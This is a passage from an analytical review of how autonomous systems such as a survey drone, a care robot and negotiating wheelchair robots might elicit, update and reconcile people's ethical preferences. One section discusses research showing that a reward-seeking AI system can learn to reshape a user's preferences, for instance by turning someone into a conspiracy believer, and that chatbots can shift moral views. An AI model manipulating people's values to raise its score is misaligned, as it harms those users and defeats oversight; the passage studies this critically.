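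The check also removes some thoughtful answers. Suppose someone takes the fruit to share with hungry neighbours and justifies this as (5, 4, 1, 3). The answer differs from the designer's numbers only in the consequences for others, but the similarity is 9/13, or about 0.69, so the software discards it. Someone who leaves the fruit purely because taking it is against the rules might answer (1, 1, 5, 1). That scores 8/16 = 0.5 against the denotation for leaving it, so the software discards it too. The check therefore tends to exclude people with unusual reasons, who most need a personal profile.

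A lower threshold would include these answers, but the software stores the designer's numbers, not the user's, so a person who was thinking of the neighbours would get the same record as someone who just wanted a peach. Donati and colleagues assume one objective set of denotations for simplicity and note that individuals could have their own. Individual denotations would help, but they would require a much longer questionnaire.

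### A situation nobody asked about

The five facts in the fruit setting can be true or false in 32 combinations, and other settings need other facts. Thirteen dilemmas will therefore cover very few of the situations an assistant encounters, so its reliability depends almost entirely on how it generalizes from recorded dispositions to new cases.

Donati and colleagues use the example of an assistant that deals with an automatic queue for its user. It could offer to swap places with a person in a wheelchair, or do nothing. Swapping has the denotation (4, 4, 4, 5) and doing nothing has (4, 4, 2, 2). If the user has a recorded disposition from a similar setting with similar options, the assistant chooses the action most like the one the user chose before.

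The difficult part is deciding what counts as similar, and the model leaves this open. Donati and colleagues list four rules that designers might adopt:

1. Use a recorded disposition if all of its options are available now, even if there are new ones as well.
2. Use it if all of the present options were in the record and the one that the user chose is still available.
3. If several dispositions apply, use the one whose setting differs from the present one in the fewest facts.
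4. If several apply, use the one whose options are most like the present ones.

They commit to none of these and mention that the assistant could also do nothing or choose at random. Later, they hope to use inductive logic programming, which derives general rules from examples, to learn a rule from recorded dispositions.

Their numbers suggest the choice of rule will be delicate. They assign the denotation (5, 2, 4, 1) to helping the clerk at the post office. By the same index, its similarity is 11/18, or 0.61, to swapping places and 9/15, or 0.60, to doing nothing. An assistant with a record of its user helping the clerk would let the person in the wheelchair go ahead, but only by a margin of about 0.01, and changing one number by one point could reverse the decision.

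Counting facts has a similar weakness. Under the third rule, "nobody is watching" counts the same as "the property is private", and a fact that isn't on the list has no effect. Donati and colleagues point out that some people who would leave the fruit on the trees might take it if more of it lay rotting on the ground. The assistant could allow for this only if a designer had thought to list rotting fruit.

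The 2024 version sorted dilemmas into 16 categories according to which of the four scales they put pressure on, and it applied a preference from one dilemma to all the others in its category. It classed someone who took the fruit and gave the law a low score as "law defying". In the questionnaire, 12 of the 88 people said they would take the fruit, but only five said they would hack their exam grades, so at least seven of the fruit takers would not. If designers put both dilemmas in the category that tests respect for the law, applying preferences across the category would give the wrong answer for most of the fruit takers.

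It is still unknown whether dispositions can work, because nobody has tried them on real people. Donati and colleagues did not collect or analyse any data for the model.

### Weights, rankings, rules and dispositions

Dispositions are one way to record a preference, but there are simpler ones. For example, a resident might tell the drone's operators, "I don't mind you flying past my house to check the nests, but never when my grandchildren are in the garden." The table shows how each type of record would represent this preference and what it would leave out.

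| Type of record | What the software might store | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Privacy 7, nests 3 | The word "never", since enough good data on nests can outweigh the grandchildren |
| Ranking | Privacy first, nests second | Amounts, since a tiny gain in privacy beats any loss of data |
| Rule | Fly past unless children are in the garden, in which case stay 200 metres away | Anything nobody thought of, such as a funeral tea in the garden |
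| Disposition | With children outside, and a choice between flying near and far, chooses far | How strong the preference is, and most of the reason for it |

Designers can combine different representations of preferences, as the values shopping basket does with weights and hard constraints. Rankings are easy to collect and compare, and the negotiating robots discussed later under conflicts use them.

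Weights are best at expressing close calls. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used them to model how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. If patient A has the value aⱼ for feature j (such as years of life gained), patient B has bⱼ, and βⱼ is the weight that a person gives to that feature, then:

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ βⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)

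P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A. If the right-hand side equals 3, the person will choose A about 95% of the time. If it equals 0.4, they will choose A about 60% of the time. Philosophers think of dispositions such as courage and fragility as matters of degree, but the formal model of a disposition maps each situation to one choice. It therefore represents someone who would help nine times in ten the same way as someone who would help six times in ten.

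Dispositions have an advantage when a choice depends on the other options available. For example, a resident offered flying heights of 40, 80 and 120 metres might pick 80 as a reasonable compromise, but pick 120 when offered only 80 and 120. Fixed scores for each height cannot reproduce these choices, because 80 would have to score higher than 120 in the first case and lower in the second. Donati and colleagues include the set of options in each record to allow for such "menu effects". Few people would call the resident irrational, but a negotiator could exploit the pattern by adding an absurdly low option to the list.

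Rules are the easiest to read and object to. Like dispositions, they let a special circumstance override what someone would normally do. Donati and colleagues think the classical logic that works for SLEEC rules may be too coarse for finer dispositions, and they plan to look at probabilistic rules and fuzzy logic.

I don't expect dispositions to be worth the added complexity for the drone soon, because a resident's firm limits are easy to write as rules, and weights can represent their other preferences.

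### Asking the same people again

All four types of record depend on people having stable ethical preferences. Donati and colleagues assume that people behave consistently in similar situations, and they attribute exceptions to an interfering factor. On this view, a helpful person who acts selfishly one day is still helpful. That may be true, but explaining exceptions this way makes the assumption hard to test with a single questionnaire.

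Boerstler and colleagues tested whether ethical preferences can be elicited reliably by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another, which used more complicated cases.

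When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals gave the same answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on every repeated pair. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because participants could change each choice after making it but did so less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over the answers that broke their usual pattern. People were least consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal, so some of the inconsistency may be indifference.

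Even with an error rate of 10 to 18%, an individual's ethical profile would help a lot in predicting their answers, whereas guessing the majority's choice would often be wrong. In the study's most evenly divided case, the more popular patient got only 53% of the answers, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. In the other two controversial cases, the majority shares were 63% and 72%, and individuals gave their usual answer 86% and 88% of the time. These individual figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers worked out each person's usual answer from the same responses. However, someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would appear to agree with themselves only about 59% of the time, well below 86%.

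Predictions for new cases are less encouraging. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed about 74% of the time. A hypothetical participant who always followed a fixed ranking would have scored about 88%, because a model fitted to 60 answers is never exact. A person's preferences in two sessions thus seem only slightly more alike than the preferences of two different people. The true difference is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people were fitted to all their sessions and so were less noisy than models fitted to one.

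Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with a larger sample of 404 people over three to five sessions. Answers to repeated cases changed 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept using many features but changed how much each one mattered. Models fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. Predictions for the least steady people also usually got worse over time.

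Someone who starts with eight considerations and ends with three may have worked out what they really care about, or they may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't tell these explanations apart and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. This supports the Exosoul team's decision to ask for justifications, even if their four scales are a crude way to collect them.

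Two weeks is also a short time. These studies can't reveal whether a resident's profile from March will still be right in October.

### From answers to actions

The kidneys and the park fruit in these experiments were hypothetical. Donati and colleagues compare their approach to a tradition in decision theory that infers people's preferences from what they choose when they have the opportunity. But a questionnaire records what people say they would choose, which may be different. For example, respondents lose nothing by refusing imaginary fruit, while accepting it means admitting they would steal.

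None of the studies described so far in this section compared people's answers with their later behaviour. The 2022 survey asked about behaviour but relied on self-reports. Boerstler and colleagues warn that doctors and kidney patients, who have a stake in such decisions, might waver more or less than the study's participants, or for different reasons.

The supermarket trials in Estonia and Austria come closest to a test, because they recorded real purchases. Shoppers bought differently once they saw the app's ratings, so their earlier purchases were a poor guide to their stated values, perhaps because they had lacked the information in the ratings.

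This creates a problem for judging a profile by how well it predicts behaviour. Someone may sincerely want to support Wikipedia but never get round to it. An assistant that predicted this person's behaviour perfectly would never donate, but the person might well prefer one that followed their answers and donated. A good ethical profile should therefore predict the choices people stand by afterwards, not their lapses.

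### Can a language model work it out?

A language model could build a profile from richer material than four numbers. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), a requirements engineering study, took this approach with role-playing games. It reports that a GPT model with guidance from anthropology correctly predicted 81% of participants' decisions in scenarios it had not seen. For example, it predicted that one participant would refuse to enter credit card details on an unfamiliar but well-designed website, while a more basic version predicted the opposite. All versions had trouble when the information about a person was partial or inconsistent.

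The 81% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the participants agreed with one another. On the five Exosoul dilemmas, guessing the majority answer would have scored 87% without using a profile. The 81% came from different scenarios, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), another test involving kidney patients, showed language models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict others. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices predicted 82% of the person's decisions, or 76% when people could also answer that they were undecided. Language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so their failure may already be out of date. The neural network's result is more lasting because it shows that 20 answers can contain enough information to predict a person's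 other answers fairly well, at least when the new questions have the same form.

Keswani and colleagues come closest to comparing personal profiles with a population default. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an old and small language model, on answers pooled from all participants. It made more errors than models fitted to each person separately, even for the people who wavered most. However, the personal and pooled models were of different types, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting a model to each person.

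Without information about an individual, a language model is least reliable on ethical questions where people disagree. A system would most need its help with these questions, because soft ethics consists mostly of them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the judgements of ten models with those of groups of people on moral dilemmas. The models did well when people largely agreed and worse as agreement fell.

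Interviewing people to fill the gap may change their views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot discussed an immoral event with each participant and pushed the participant's rating of it up if it was low and down if it was high. The effects lasted. That chatbot was instructed to persuade, so a neutral interviewer might have no such influence. But a company that sells both the drone and the interviewer would have a reason to prefer relaxed residents, and a slightly leading question could be hard to spot.

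### A test that would settle it

Existing evidence suggests that people's answers to contested moral questions are stable enough over two weeks to be worth collecting. But nobody has shown that a profile built from such answers predicts people's later, real choices in new situations better than a population default does.

The rehabilitation centre with the care robot would be a good place to test whether ethical preferences can be elicited and represented reliably. Each patient would fill in a profile on arrival. The software would use it to predict the patient's real decisions over the next two months, such as whether to let family members see exercise results or whether to train with the door open. The predictions would stay sealed, because a robot that acted on them could influence those decisions. The researchers would record what patients actually chose and ask them a week later whether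 they still agreed with their choices.

The profile should be tested against two simpler methods: predicting that each patient will do what most patients do, and asking each patient one direct question in advance, such as "May your family see your results?" The test should count only decisions on which patients differ, since any method will succeed where 95% of them agree.

If the profile predicted the choices patients stood by clearly better than the majority guess did, the central premise of runtime ethical reasoning would have much stronger support. If it beat the majority guess but did worse than the direct question, the robot should just ask. If even a patient's own earlier choices in the same situation predicted no better than the majority guess, the problem would lie in the preferences themselves, and a better questionnaire or representation would not help.

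## When should a system change an ethical requirement?

Suppose that in March the drone's operators have an accurate ethical profile for every household under the flight path. In May, a resident who had accepted flights at 60 metres complains about one. The software has to determine whether to change its record of the resident's preferences, and at least three different events could have caused the complaint.

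| What happened | What the software should change | Was the drone right to fly low before? |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's grandchildren came to stay, and the resident has never wanted flights while they are in the garden | The flight, but not the record | Yes, while they were away |
| The resident never liked low flights, but the software had guessed otherwise | The record, and perhaps other records based on the same guess | No |
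| The resident was burgled and no longer wants a camera nearby | The record, from that date on | Yes |

Let θ be what the resident wants, θ̂ the system's record of it, and c the circumstances. The planner chooses a flight using θ̂ and c. When the grandchildren arrive, only c changes. When the software has inferred the wrong preference, θ stays the same but θ̂ needs correcting. After the burglary, θ itself changes, so a correct record becomes wrong.

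Each way of confusing these events leads to a different mistake. If the software rewrites the record because the grandchildren are visiting, the drone will stay away long after they have gone home. If it treats a wrong guess as a change of mind, nobody will apologise for the earlier flights or check the neighbours' records. If it treats a change of mind as a small correction, it will average the resident's new view with years of outdated answers.

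The line between a changed preference and changed circumstances is not always clear. The resident may always have wanted more privacy when feeling unsafe, in which case the burglary changed only the circumstances. A practical test is whether the resident would want the old arrangement back once the burglar is in prison. If so, the record needs a condition that can end, and if not, it needs a new preference.

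The resident may also just be having a bad day. People in the kidney experiments described earlier often gave different answers to the same question within two weeks. Keswani and colleagues also found that statistical models of the same person's answers agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Pure noise would not depend on the gap, so some people's views were probably drifting. To choose a method, a designer has to know whether someone is changing their mind or wavering. Giving recent choices more weight suits the first case, and methods that resist noise suit the second.

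### Loosening requirements

Existing methods for changing requirements during operation mostly deal with changed circumstances. One is RELAX, introduced earlier as a language for loosening requirements. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, in *RELAX*, say that analysts should first ask whether a requirement must always hold. If it must, it is an invariant, and the system may not loosen it. Otherwise, the analysts list the relevant facts about the environment, the sensors that can measure them, and the other requirements that loosening this one would affect. If the environment is too uncertain for the system to meet the requirement in full, they add a phrase such as "as many as possible" to it.

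The case study is a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old widow with high blood pressure. Her fridge is supposed to detect all the food packages inside it, but some food has no electronic tag, so the analysts loosen this requirement to detecting as many packages as possible. This makes her diet harder to plan but lets the system divert resources to an emergency. The system may also let Mary drink less than the minimum for a while, as long as she eventually reaches it.

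The software decides during operation how far to loosen a requirement, but people decide beforehand which requirements it can loosen. For the drone, analysts might allow it to loosen "stay 50 metres from houses", because a weak battery may call for a shorter route. A resident might consider that requirement an invariant. A weak battery is also a poor reason to expect people to accept less privacy.

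RELAX also assumes that someone can measure how well the system meets a loosened requirement. It formally defines "as early as possible" so that satisfaction is greatest if something happens immediately and declines with delay, but never reaches zero. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) criticises this as vague, since one can only claim a degree of satisfaction. If a resident asked for "as few low flights as possible" and got 40 a day, the system would still be meeting the request to some degree.

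### Planning for failure

Souza (2012), in *Requirements-based Software System Adaptation*, lets the requirements themselves change. An awareness requirement is a requirement about how often another requirement succeeds or fails. In Souza's example of a program that schedules meetings, one awareness requirement is that the success rate for collecting people's timetables should not fall two weeks in a row. An evolution requirement specifies how to change the requirements when an awareness requirement fails. In this example, the program may loosen the limit to three weeks in a row, but at most once every three months.

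Evolution requirements consist of simple operations, such as suspending a requirement, changing a parameter, waiting, or warning a person. Souza tested the approach in simulations of an ambulance dispatch system. For the drone, an awareness requirement might be that 95% of flights each month pass without an objection. The matching evolution requirement might be to raise the flight height by 20 metres and notify the village after any month that misses this target.

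This approach is easy to inspect because people can read in advance what will trigger a change and what the change will be. But the analysts have to anticipate both, as Souza acknowledges. The software also has to detect whether a requirement has succeeded. A program can check whether it has collected a timetable, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that a flight upset nobody.

Some sensible responses to technical failure are also perverse when the failing requirement is ethical. A scheduling target that keeps failing may have been unrealistic, so it makes sense to loosen it, but the drone's repeated invasions of people's privacy are no reason to lower the standard. In another of Souza's examples, the program relies on the assumption that everyone uses its calendar. If they don't, the program replaces the assumption with a task that enforces the calendar's use. This is harmless enough for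 calendars, but it solves the problem by changing people's behaviour to suit the software.

### Changing the weights

Other methods keep the same list of desirable qualities but change how much each one counts. *A Survey on Preferences of Quality Attributes in the Decision-making* (Garcia Paucar and Bencomo) found that very few methods for self-adaptive systems do this without human involvement. In one method for smart homes, for example, occupants who dislike the result of an adaptation can revise the settings themselves.

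One of the automatic methods, by Peng and colleagues, ranks each quality from 1 to 10. A feedback controller then adjusts the ranks according to the measured quality of the service and the business value it earns. Another method, by Bencomo and colleagues, calculates "surprise", which is how far new data shift the system's beliefs about its environment. After a big surprise, the system may adapt or report an abnormal situation.

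In Peng's method, the best weights are those that produce the best results, but a resident's ethical preferences can't be chosen this way. If the controller detects that the drone earns more when privacy has a rank of 3 instead of 7, the higher earnings are evidence about the market for survey data, not about how much privacy the residents want. Surprise is more useful here because it can alert operators that their information about the village may be out of date. However, it doesn't show whether the residents have changed their minds or the software was wrong about them from the start.

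### Adaptive fairness

*On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems* (Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues, 2021) deals with fairness, a directly ethical requirement. Its example is a supermarket's online shop during a pandemic. The shop's initial fairness requirements include giving all shoppers equal access to goods. When queues grow, the supermarket gives elderly shoppers priority from 10 am to 1 pm on working days. When stocks run low, it limits everyone to 20 items per trip. The government then requires the shop to sell health-related items without restriction, which conflicts with both the supermarket's rules.

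The system keeps three linked models during operation: the fairness requirements and who specified them, the actions that would satisfy them, and the resources that each action affects. If two actions affect the same resource, their requirements may conflict. For example, the shop can enforce priority for the elderly by removing items from younger shoppers' baskets or redirecting them out of the shop. Removing items affects orders, which the rule on health-related items also depends on, so Farahani and colleagues consider redirecting shoppers safer.

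But a 40-year-old who needs medicine at 11 am can't buy it after being turned away, so this "safer" action also breaks the government's rule. The software doesn't detect this conflict, which a shopper would notice immediately, because its models link the two actions to different resources.

Farahani and colleagues assume that people have already specified the fairness requirements precisely, and they leave the techniques for carrying out the adaptation to future work. In their example, the supermarket and the government introduce all the new requirements in response to new circumstances or better knowledge, and none arises because shoppers have changed their minds. The approach could help a system adapt to new fairness rules once it has them, but it doesn't detect when people's idea of fairness has changed.

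### An illustration: complaints about the drone

A system that revises its requirements based on feedback needs a way to infer from complaints whether a requirement should change. Autili and colleagues leave open whether it should use probabilities, fuzzy logic or something else. The example below uses probabilities, and all its numbers are invented.

Thirty households live under a route that the drone flies at 60 metres. The software starts with a probability of 0.2 that most of them object to low flights. In any week of low flights, each household has a 10% chance of complaining if most object and a 2% chance if most don't. The operators have set the drone to climb to 100 metres when the probability that most households object exceeds 0.7.

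In the first week, three households complain and 27 don't. A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies these odds by how much better one hypothesis predicts each household's behaviour than the other:

new odds = 0.25 × (0.10/0.02)³ × (0.90/0.98)²⁷ ≈ 3.1

The new probability is 3.1/(1 + 3.1), or about 0.76, so the drone climbs.

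Now suppose that one person sent all three complaints. If the software treats each message as coming from a different household, it gets 0.76 again and the drone still climbs. If it counts households, there is one complaint and 29 silences:

new odds = 0.25 × (0.10/0.02) × (0.90/0.98)²⁹ ≈ 0.11

The probability is then about 0.10, which is lower than before anyone complained. Two extra messages from the same person have turned evidence that the village is content into evidence that it isn't. The repeated complaints are weak evidence about the other 29 households, but they show that this household cares a great deal, and the software should put that in the household's own record.

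Counting households can also mislead, because it assumes that households that don't complain are content. If 15 of the households don't know who operates the drone or how to complain, their silence isn't evidence either way. One complaint among the other 15 households gives a probability of about 0.28, almost three times as high as when every silence is counted.

The threshold is also an ethical choice. The drone should climb when the expected harm of flying low exceeds the expected harm of flying high. A threshold of 0.7 therefore implies that a needlessly high flight, with its poorer data, is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as a low flight over a village that objects. Few residents would agree with that weighting or realise that the threshold implied it.

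### Too slow, then too fast

The calculation assumes that the villagers' preferences stay the same while the software learns about them. Suppose no one complains in the first two weeks, and the probability of widespread objection falls to about 0.0015. Then a series of burglaries turns the village against the camera, and three households complain each week. The first week of complaints raises the probability to only 0.02, and the drone doesn't climb until after the third week. If the complaints began after a quiet year, the drone would take far longer to climb.

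The software could respond faster by gradually discounting old evidence, but it would overreact to one bad week. The right discount rate depends on how often people really change their minds, which is hard to know for a new kind of machine.

A different fault would make the drone alternate between 60 and 100 metres. Suppose three households complain, the drone climbs to 100 metres, and nobody complains the following week. If the software treats this like a quiet week at 60 metres, the probability falls from 0.76 to 0.20 and the drone comes back down. The same three households complain again, the probability rises to 0.75, and the drone climbs again. This could continue indefinitely even though no one has changed their mind. Silence about flights at 100 metres is not evidence that people accept flights at 60, so the software is treating a change of circumstances as new information about preferences.

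Engineers could require a minimum time between revisions, like Souza's limit of one every three months. That would slow the cycle but not end it. A better fix is to update the probability only after weeks of low flights. But once the drone has climbed, it gets no more evidence about low flights and may stay at 100 metres long after people have stopped minding. It would have to fly low again to collect more, or someone would have to ask the residents.

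Frequent revision can cause problems even when each change is justified. Residents may find a drone that changes height unpredictably more disturbing than one that always flies a little too low, and every change may also require checking the system again. Autili and colleagues list the stability of adaptation among the unsolved engineering problems.

### When the system changes what people want

A system that learns by trial and error to minimise complaints about a drone could do so by annoying people less, making it harder to complain, or getting people to mind the drone less.

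Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine the last possibility mathematically. In standard models of decision-making, a fixed reward function scores the results of each action. In theirs, the score also depends on the person's present state of mind, θₜ, which the system's actions can change. If sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action, a system that tries to please people at each moment over H steps maximises:

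R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H)

The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he hates it and the system scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who enjoys them, so each later one scores +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by changing Bob. The system can do this without intending any harm, because the score counts Bob's satisfaction regardless of what caused it.

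One remedy is to judge the system's actions by what Bob wanted at the start. That protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the system scores best by keeping him that way and drawing him back if he begins to doubt. Retraining the system periodically may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same. For the drone, following the original preferences would mean ignoring the resident's change of mind after the burglary.

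A system that plans only one step ahead has less opportunity to influence people, but it can still do so. Clickbait, for instance, gets an immediate click but loses the reader's trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most cautious requires that the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as having it do nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets that requirement.

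Carroll and colleagues use these toy examples to show that such failures can happen, and don't estimate how often they do. The drone in the illustration wouldn't manipulate anyone, since it only updates a probability and changes height. The danger is greater if a learning system can choose what to tell residents, or if operators keep adjusting the software until complaints fall.

The strict standard may also be more practical for the drone than for Bob. For a drone, doing nothing clearly means staying on the ground. Both before and after the burglary, the resident might prefer a route 200 metres from the house to no flights at all, if they value the nest surveys enough. Operators could start with routes like this and use more disputed ones only after asking.

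Later work has broadened the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that when a system aims only to satisfy expressed preferences, people's satisfaction doesn't show whether the system is respecting their agency or shaping what they want. If so, a fall in complaints doesn't show that a drone is treating a village well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from individuals to whole populations, whose values also shift through culture, generational change and sudden changes in the environment. This matters for a village, where one persuasive household may change several others' views.

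Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how people's preferences would have developed without the system. Researchers could approximate this by surveying a similar village that has no drone. If people become relaxed about low flights only in the village with the drone, the drone has probably influenced them. The comparison wouldn't show whether the influence was acceptable, because residents might have learned that the camera does switch off over gardens, or they might just have given up objecting.

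### The privacy cost of paying attention

To tell a change of circumstances from a change of mind, the software needs data about the circumstances, including when the grandchildren are in the garden. A burglar could use the same data to find out when the house is empty. Farahani and colleagues describe a similar problem in their supermarket example, where the system can't give priority to elderly shoppers without collecting people's ages.

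Anonymous complaints protect people who are afraid of annoying their neighbours, but the software can't detect whether three of them came from one person. As a compromise, the village hall could give each household a random code. The operators could then count households without knowing their names, although a complaint about a particular garden would still reveal who had sent it.

Asking people often requires less data than watching them. A resident can report that the grandchildren are staying until Sunday, and the software can delete the message on Monday. But residents have to remember to send the message, and if they forget, the drone will fly over their garden. Collecting less data may mean accepting some avoidable mistakes like this.

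### Who should confirm a change?

Farahani and colleagues think that involving people in every change to a fairness requirement would be impractical and too expensive, so they favour automation. In the values shopping basket described earlier, only the user can change a stated value. The care robot's designers leave revisions to a group of experts. The meta-requirements suggested earlier for the drone fall between these approaches, since only inferred preferences must be confirmed first.

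The best choice depends partly on what has happened. If the resident has already said that flights should stop when the grandchildren visit, nobody needs to confirm the rule at each visit. If the software detects signs that it guessed wrongly or that the resident has changed their mind, it should ask, because the resident can usually clear this up in one sentence.

The direction of the change matters too. If the drone wrongly moves away from a house, the agency loses some data but can repeat the survey, whereas a drone that wrongly moves closer may film something the resident can't make private again. It therefore seems reasonable to let the drone move away immediately, for a limited time, and to require confirmation before it comes closer.

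A person's confirmation is worth less if the system has influenced that person. Bob, for example, would confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories. If software has been reassuring residents about low flights for months, someone independent of the operators should ask both the residents and people who have moved away what they want.

Confirmation can also become a formality if people get requests every day and approve them all without reading them. The operators would then have a record of consent that means very little.

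A trial at the rehabilitation centre could provide evidence on this. Researchers would randomly assign patients to three groups. In the first, the robot would apply inferred changes immediately and inform the patient. In the second, it would wait for the patient to confirm them. In the third, staff would review them once a week. A month later, the researchers would ask the patients which changes they had wanted and whether the robot had missed any. If the patients agreed in advance, the researchers could also have the robot occasionally propose a change that contradicted what a patient had said the day before, to find out who was approving requests without reading them.

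If patients rejected very few automatic changes and ignored most requests for confirmation, Farahani and colleagues would have a good case for automation, at least where mistakes are easy to undo. The robot should ask first if patients often rejected automatic changes but answered requests carefully. Staff review would be justified only if it caught mistakes that patients had approved.

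## How should conflicts between stakeholders be settled?

The conservation agency may want a low flight that one household refuses, even when the drone's record of every household is accurate and up to date. Better information won't settle this conflict, because neither side has misunderstood the other. The system needs a way to decide which of them loses, at least this time.

*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed method for settling a smaller conflict, over which of two people uses a lift first. Robots negotiate on behalf of their users, and the researchers tested the software on real robots.

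### Two wheelchairs and one lift

In one example, Alice is an athlete with an injured leg, and Bob is elderly and late for a flight. Each is crossing an airport in a wheelchair with an assistive robot. Both robots reach a lift with room for only one wheelchair and one robot. The robots negotiate only when they detect a clash like this. Otherwise, their ordinary control software runs.

Alice and Bob have each filled in an ethical profile in an app. It lists dispositions (here, tendencies to give way to certain kinds of people), which the user grades from 1 to 5. The grades depend on the context, as Alice's do:

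| Give precedence to | At the airport | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| Injured people | 3 | 4 |
| People in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| People travelling with a pet | 2 | Not applicable |
| People with serious medical conditions | Not applicable | 3 |

Users also tick the conditions that apply to them, such as "elderly" or "injured". The robot can detect others, such as a late change to Bob's departure gate. Each true condition activates a disposition, so Bob's age activates "give precedence to elderly people". The score of a task t, in context C, for someone with conditions S, is the sum of the grades of the dispositions d that S activates:

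score(t, C, S) = Σ rank(d, C)

If the task would go against a disposition, its grade counts as negative.

An offer consists of the task that a robot wants to do and some of its user's true conditions. The first offer discloses one condition, and each later offer adds another, starting with those that the user's own profile grades highest. The robot that receives an offer oᵢ scores it using its own user's grades. It then subtracts the score of ō, an offer containing all of its own user's conditions:

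U(oᵢ, ō) = score(oᵢ) − score(ō)

What it does next depends on the result:

1. If U is greater than zero, it accepts, and the other robot goes first.
2. If not, and it still has offers to make, it rejects the offer and sends its next one.
3. If it has run out of offers, it sends an empty one and keeps listening.
4. If it has run out and has just received an empty offer, it quits without agreement.

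Bob's robot starts by disclosing that he is elderly, which scores 2 in Alice's profile. Alice has an injury and a fear of flying, which Memon and colleagues score at 4 in total. Her robot computes 2 − 4 = −2 and rejects the offer. The published table grades the injury at 3 but has no grade for fear of flying, which presumably supplies the fourth point. Without that point, the result would be −1 and the robot would still reject the offer.

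Alice's robot replies by disclosing her injury. Bob's own conditions score 7 on his profile, so even if he gave injured people the top grade, the result would be 5 − 7 = −2. His robot rejects the offer and adds that he is about to miss his flight. Alice gives emergencies 5, so Bob's offer now scores 2 + 5 = 7. Subtracting 4 leaves 3, so her robot accepts. Bob takes the lift, and Alice waits for it to return or looks for another.

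Neither robot compares Alice's numbers with Bob's, so it doesn't matter if Alice or Bob grades more generously than the other. Bob goes first because Alice's own profile favours him.

Alice and Bob could also have settled this by talking, but Memon and colleagues argue that people may not share a language, may be shy, or may not want to discuss their health with a stranger. They would still let users take back control and negotiate in person.

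### Tests on real robots

Memon and colleagues invented ten users, drawing on 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions, and paired each user with every other. Two small TurtleBot 4 robots negotiated for each of the 45 pairs, four times over an airport lift and four times over a narrow hospital corridor. The results always matched those that one researcher had worked out by hand and another had checked.

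They reached agreement in 140 of the 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of the 180 hospital runs (73.3%). Repeated runs always gave the same result, so 35 of the 45 pairs reached agreement in the airport setting and 33 in the hospital setting. For 16 pairs, the result differed between the two settings. A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and 1.07 at most.

Negotiation time depended mainly on the number of rounds and grew roughly in proportion to it, so larger profiles were not a problem in themselves. With 100 dispositions and 100 true conditions, a negotiation took 11.5 seconds on the robots, or about 6 on an external computer. But the invented users had at most eight true conditions, so speed is unlikely to be a serious problem at a lift.

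In the other quarter or so of cases, neither robot would give way. This happened to Alice and Bob at the airport, because the profiles Memon and colleagues wrote for the experiments differ from those in the worked example. When neither gives way, the robots use a built-in rule such as first come, first served, and the one that loses can wait or change its plan. Memon and colleagues describe these rules as informed by hard ethics. But few laws cover who enters a lift first, and neither user chose the rule.

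The robots agree only when one user's own profile already puts the other's needs first. When both users think they should go first, the negotiation fails and the built-in rule decides. The agreement rate of over 73% therefore mostly measures how often the ten invented users are willing to give way.

When people are very considerate, the outcome can depend on whose robot makes the first offer. Suppose Alice, who is injured, gives elderly people 5 and injured people 2, while Bob, who is elderly, does the reverse. If Bob's robot makes the first offer, Alice's accepts it at once and Bob goes first. If Alice's robot starts, she goes first. The winner never depended on who started in the experiments, but the rules don't prevent it.

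### Grades that don't add up

A profile puts dispositions in order, but the robots add the grades as if they were amounts, so changing a grade can change the outcome even when the order stays the same. Suppose Alice's injury, with a grade of 3, is the only disposition that applies to her, and she meets an elderly traveller with a cat. Her robot computes 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and gives way, even though she ranks injuries above both old age and pets. If she had given injuries a 4, her order of priorities would be the same, but the result would be 4 − 4 = 0 and her robot would refuse.

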